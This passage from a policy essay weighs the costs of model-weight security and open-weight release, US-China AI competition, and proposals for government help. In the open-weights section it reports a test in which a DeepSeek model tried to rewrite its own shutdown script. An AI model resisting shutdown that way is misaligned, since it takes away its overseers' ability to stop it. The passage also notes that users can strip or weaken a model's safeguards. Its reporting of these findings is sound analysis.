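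Suppose that Birch, an invented developer that sells $600 million a year of access to a closed model, starts publishing its weights. It saves $30 million by relaxing the protection of finished models, but still has to guard unfinished models, methods and customers' data. Theft would now cost it $100 million instead of $500 million, so at a 4% annual chance of theft, its expected loss falls from $20 million to $4 million. The two savings come to $46 million. If other companies hosting the model take a tenth of Birch's sales, it loses $60 million and ends up $14 million worse off, unless wider use of its models brings in money some other way. If they take only a twentieth, it ends up $16 million better off. With numbers like these, whether publishing pays would probably depend mostly on the effect on sales, and security would be a minor consideration.

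Birch also couldn't reverse its decision to publish. Anthropic could withdraw two models in an afternoon, but Moonshot could not have done the same with K3 after 27 July. If testers find a dangerous ability in a published model, the developer can release a safer version but can't make people switch to it.

Users can also remove the safeguards, as a thief could. Özcan and colleagues note that users can even weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it to their own work. Users who run the weights themselves also lose the developer's server-side filters, which can make the model less safe. In November the research group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. DeepSeek's new policy sensibly requires the company to test a model without its server-side filters before publishing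 the weights.

A developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking. K3.1 Pro lost 9.5 points on the hacking test as a result, which also makes it less useful to people who defend networks, because they need the same skills. Closed developers sometimes accept this drawback too. Alibaba removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data, even though it can also monitor that model's users.

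Most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models who gains from a release, counting theft as one of several ways to get an equivalent model without it. In the baseline case, well-equipped attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. If each finds one at a constant rate, then

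**Share with a substitute after *t* years = 1 − e^(−*t* / average wait)**

After one year, about 61% of the well-equipped attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute even without publication, so publication would make a difference only to the rest. Amateur criminals, who can neither steal a model nor build one, would get almost the full benefit of publication. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and different rates can make any of the release policies look best. But Commey's model shows why publishing weights can cost a developer little and still do considerable harm to others.

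### How do the two governments treat open weights?

China's draft export controls of 16 October would make publication easier than other ways of sending a model abroad. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese developer that wants foreign companies to host its model would therefore have a legal reason to publish it.

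The exemption may not cover the act of publishing, since a model isn't public until someone has released it. The simplified licence is presumably for that step, and officials could still refuse one for a model they considered too dangerous. Moonshot nevertheless posted K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American company's website, 19 days after the draft appeared.

American limits on Chinese AI so far mostly concern government use. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and Congress later told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would generally keep AI from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which could make downloading a Chinese model illegal.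 It has not become law, and the United States seems to have no general ban on using Chinese open weights.

The concern behind these proposals is about competition as well as security. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But a ban would hurt the American companies that depend on Chinese models. In July Nvidia, Perplexity and others signed an open letter from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to argue that frontier open and closed models should coexist. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this, since it sells chips to people who run either kind.

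A ban would be hard to enforce against individuals who already have the files, but large companies would probably comply. Chinese developers would then lose some of the foreign users who make publishing worthwhile. They might focus on users in other countries, or close their best models and charge for access. If they closed those models, they would have to protect the weights for as long as they were worth stealing.

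## Would strict weight security slow American developers relative to Chinese ones?

Strict weight security would shrink the American lead only if it slowed American research more than Chinese research. That may well happen, but nobody has measured the slowdown in either country. If security slowed American research by 20% and Chinese research by 5%, the lead would shrink by a little under two months a year.

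### Who makes the competitive argument?

The competitive argument against strict security has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong security slows research.
2. American developers would have to adopt it.
3. Chinese developers would not adopt it, or would pay less for it.
4. The American lead would therefore shrink.

Companies have published parts of this argument, mostly about competitors in general. Google DeepMind (2024) warned when it introduced its safety framework that stronger protections might "slow down the rate of innovation". Nine months later, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's measures benefit society much less if other developers don't adopt them too. The company kept a similar warning in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to add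 protections while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that stopping the best-resourced states from stealing weights seems "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do it within about two years except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of other work that the effect would be similar. Karnofsky thought some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome such a pause as an opportunity, but the post doesn't name them, so they could be American or Chinese.

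The full argument, that strict security would slow American developers and let China win, appears mainly in the work of people who reject it. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner attributes it only to "some". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, describes a related view among AI companies, their lobbyists and some conservatives that developers already have good reasons to protect themselves, and that the United States should innovate quickly while export controls hold China back. It would be unfair to treat either summary as the industry's official position.

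### How well do the premises hold?

Security slows research, mainly by restricting access to the newest models. It is less clear that American developers would have to adopt strict security, since no law requires it. Ailabwatch, a newsletter that follows the companies' safety policies, reports that their published plans call for only SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful models, and expresses doubt that the companies will follow even those plans.

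Anthropic promises to slow down in one case. If it has a model that can automate the work of large AI research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. By its own recommendations, making that argument would probably require security close to SL4. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since OpenAI and Google count as competitors, a large American lead over China wouldn't be enough to trigger the delay.

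Developers do sometimes slow down without such a lead. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training of its strongest models that month and, like Anthropic, promised to develop AI more slowly. The pledges followed public warnings about AI safety in general, not about theft, but they make it harder to claim that a leading company could never accept a delay. Rebuilding a network during a pause would also interrupt less research.

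The premise about China combines two possibilities. Chinese developers might neglect security, which would save time but leave them exposed, or they might adopt it and pay less because the state helps. State funding doesn't necessarily speed up research, though. Of the three parts of the security burden, only lost research output slows a developer directly. Spending on security slows research if the money would otherwise have gone to chips or researchers, and travel limits slow it if researchers learn less or leave. China could therefore have a much lower burden than the United States but gain little speed from it.

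### What would happen to a seven-month lead?

Suppose that American and Chinese developers would progress at the same pace without strict security, and that one month of progress is what a developer achieves in a month at that pace.

**Lead after a year = lead now + American progress − Chinese progress**

Security changes the American lead only if it slows one country's developers more than the other's. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, and security slows its research by 20% and China's by 5%. American developers then make 9.6 months of progress in a year and Chinese developers make 11.4, so the lead falls to 7 + 9.6 − 11.4 = 5.2 months. If security slowed research in both countries by 20%, or in both by 50%, the lead would still be seven months.

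Copying makes the difference matter less. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, that half can't move faster than the American frontier. Chinese progress is then half of 9.6 plus half of 11.4, or 10.5 months, and the lead falls only to 6.1. In general,

**Lead lost in a year = 12 × (American slowdown − Chinese slowdown) × (1 − share copied)**

| Lead now (months) | American slowdown | Chinese slowdown | Share of Chinese progress copied | Lead after a year (months) |
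| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 20% | 5% | None | **5.2** |
| 7 | 20% | 5% | Half | **6.1** |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | None | **7.0** |
| 7 | 10% | 0% | None | **5.8** |
| 7 | 50% | 5% | None | **1.6** |
| 7 | 10% | 20% | None | **8.2** |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | None | **2.2** |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | None | **−1.4** (China ahead) |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's four-month average gap between open-weight and closed models. If the difference stayed at 15 points and there were no copying, a seven-month lead would last almost four years and a four-month lead just over two. If AI doubled the pace of research in both countries, each lead would last half as long.

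Both slowdowns in this table are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Estimates of the American lead are better, though they vary with the test and the date. The most disputed figure is the share of China's progress that comes from copying American models. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which could mean a quarter or three quarters. Mahmood (2026) argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. Mahmood also recommends a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement by American intelligence agencies, on how much capability China gains from each kind of theft. Such an estimate would be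 very useful to this debate.

The formula leaves out isolation's effect on distillation, which could reverse the result. Customers can't reach a model on an isolated network, so Chinese developers couldn't distil it. If isolation halved what they gained from copying, Chinese progress in the 20% and 5% example would fall from 10.5 months to 8.1, and the American lead would grow to 8.5 months. To get this benefit, the developer would have to stop selling its best model, which would be hard for a company that depends on subscription revenue.

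### Does the leader have the most to lose?

Aschenbrenner's main reply to the competitive argument is that companies confuse their own interests with the country's. A 10% slowdown could hurt one American developer in its competition with the others, but the country would still benefit if they all accepted it.

If Anthropic alone slowed down by 20%, it would fall 2.4 months behind OpenAI in a year, which could be ruinous when their models are so close. If a common rule slowed every American developer by 20%, none would fall behind another, but the United States would still lose 1.8 months to China in the example without copying. GovAI concluded that if Anthropic blames a collective-action problem, it should push harder for regulation.

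Mahmood makes the same case from the government's side, arguing that companies bear only part of the harm from theft and that Congress should therefore have the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every AI developer. The defence authorisation act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI, but the framework covers only its direct contractors and has no deadline for taking effect.

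A developer slowed by security can still keep a larger lead if the security prevents enough theft. Theft is possible but not certain under either weak or strong security, so Aschenbrenner exaggerates the choice when he compares an edge that grows at 90% of full speed with no edge at all because China has "instantly stolen" everything. A fairer test is how much security must reduce the chance of theft to offset the slowdown. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead and security shortens the lead by 1.8 months a year, security must cut the annual chance of theft by about 26 percentage points. If half of Chinese progress is copied, the threshold is 13 points. With a four-month lead and no copying, it is 45 points, because there is less to protect. These thresholds are high for SL5 if it is imposed immediately and permanently, but much easier to meet for measures that slow research by only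 1% or 2%.

Aschenbrenner's case was stronger when he expected American developers to be years ahead. In 2024 he wrote that they would be if they kept their secrets, but warned that they would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Two and a half years later, their lead is a matter of months. The leaks he predicted could explain why it is so small, but so could published research, distillation and good Chinese engineering.

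He also feared that China would build data centres faster than the United States, so it might win just by matching American models. For now, the United States has far more computing power. Mahmood cites an estimate that Google alone has five times as much AI computing power as all Chinese organisations combined. China's shortage of computing power limits what it could do with a stolen model, unless the government pooled the country's chips in one national project, which Mahmood considers possible.

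Arnold's argument depends less on the size of the lead. Secure data centres and trustworthy supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a developer that waits until its model is dangerous will be too late. Arnold thinks the most advanced laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies. The comparison is reasonable for the harm a theft could do, but AI developers, unlike nuclear plants, have to replace their main product every few months to stay in business.

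In an essay about American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that America's task is largely to avoid wasting its advantage and to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Stronger weight security seems a natural part of that, yet the company's own policy presents SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

### A forecast that can be checked

One detailed forecast contradicts the idea that Chinese developers would neglect security. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, rates the security of two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. It uses RAND's five classes of attacker but defines each security level more narrowly. To reach a level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of preventing that class of attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. The levels for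 secrets concern theft of the most important recent research.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBrain, weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | **3.3** | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0.5 | 1.2 | **3.4** | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | **2.4** | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0.3 | 0.8 | **1.5** | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

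In the forecast, DeepCent's weight security starts far behind OpenBrain's and overtakes it by the end of 2026. Dean expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which would bring government security. The Chinese state would also fear American sabotage, because the United States would have better AI hackers. China would concentrate its work in a single zone, which is easier to guard than data centres scattered across America.

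The American half of the forecast has been fairly accurate. Dean forecast a score of 3.3 for OpenBrain in December 2026, and assessments the Financial Times reported on 4 December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two scales aren't identical, but the real companies seem to be slightly behind the forecast.

The Chinese half of Dean's forecast looks much less accurate. There is no public sign of a merger. Chinese developers still compete, hire each other's engineers and, in several cases, publish their best weights. There is also no public evidence that any of them improved their security from roughly level 1 to level 3 this year. Dean's prediction about staff was closer. Dean expected China to start aggressively watching and separating its researchers by mid-2027, and the travel approval requirement is a milder step in that direction that came earlier.

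The forecast predicts that China will steal OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. This may be hard to check, since a real theft could stay secret for years. Dean cites a poll at an AI security workshop in which 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would probably steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. People at such a workshop were probably more worried than most experts.

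Dean also predicted how much sabotage would slow each side. In this forecast, by December 2027, American attacks reduce DeepCent's AI-driven research speed-up by 40%, even though DeepCent has isolated its network, and Chinese attacks reduce OpenBrain's by 5%. These numbers are guesses about AI systems far beyond today's, but they illustrate a gap in the competitive argument, which includes the research time lost to security but not the time that would be lost to sabotage without it. On these estimates, China could have the stronger reason to accept slow, strict security, and if it did, the American lead might grow, as in the table row where China slows down more.

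### Who else could pay?

Most proposals to ease the problem would move some of the cost from developers to the government. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls the security of frontier developers "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Other dangerous industries offer a model. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, among others, and found that regulators and industry groups had created them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The rules use rewards and penalties to change companies' incentives.

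Arnold proposes that the government treat security spending as a "strategic co-investment" and apply the strictest rules only to high-risk models. Those models would need government-audited data centres, cleared staff and official secrecy, while low-risk ones would remain unregulated. This could greatly limit the slowdown. If strict rules halved the speed of research on high-risk models, and that research were a tenth of a developer's work, its total research output would fall by 5%. At a frontier company the share might be closer to half, which would make the loss 25%.

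Developers could also share secure data centres. Suppose five developers would each spend $400 million a year securing an isolated site, including $300 million for guards, network design and chip testing that they could share. Securing five separate sites would cost $2 billion a year, while securing a shared one would cost $800 million, or $160 million per developer. But one intruder might then reach all five companies' weights, and the companies would need protection from each other. Sharing only the design work is less risky. The SL5 Task Force, which had about 40 people from across the industry when Thiergart described it in 2025, already does some of this.

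Lohn would also make relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright conditional on security. Lohn argues that if taxpayers and the public make these sacrifices for American AI, the benefits should not go to China. Developers would still pay for security under this plan, but they would get valuable public support in return, and any rival that wanted the same support would have to meet the same condition.

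Another advantage of Lohn's plan is that it gives developers no reason to underrate their own models, because its conditions are attached to a power line or a loan guarantee rather than to how dangerous a model is. Karnofsky complained that Anthropic's old policy created bad incentives. GovAI explains that the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause.

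Congress is considering cheaper help against distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for developers and bring companies together on cyber defence. One sponsor said staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies. Guidance would spare each developer some duplicated work without slowing its research much, but it would do little to protect weights.

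Starting early might recover some of the time that researchers would lose to approvals and isolated networks, which none of this money could do. Aschenbrenner expects the government to impose extreme security eventually, and thinks that developers who have built it up gradually will lose much less time than those who start from nothing. A developer that works 5% slower for three years loses 1.8 months of progress, while one that waits and then has to stop for half a year loses six. Even half a year may be optimistic, since 15 of the 27 participants in the same poll doubted that a government budget of over $100 billion could bring a whole frontier developer to SL5 in under six months.
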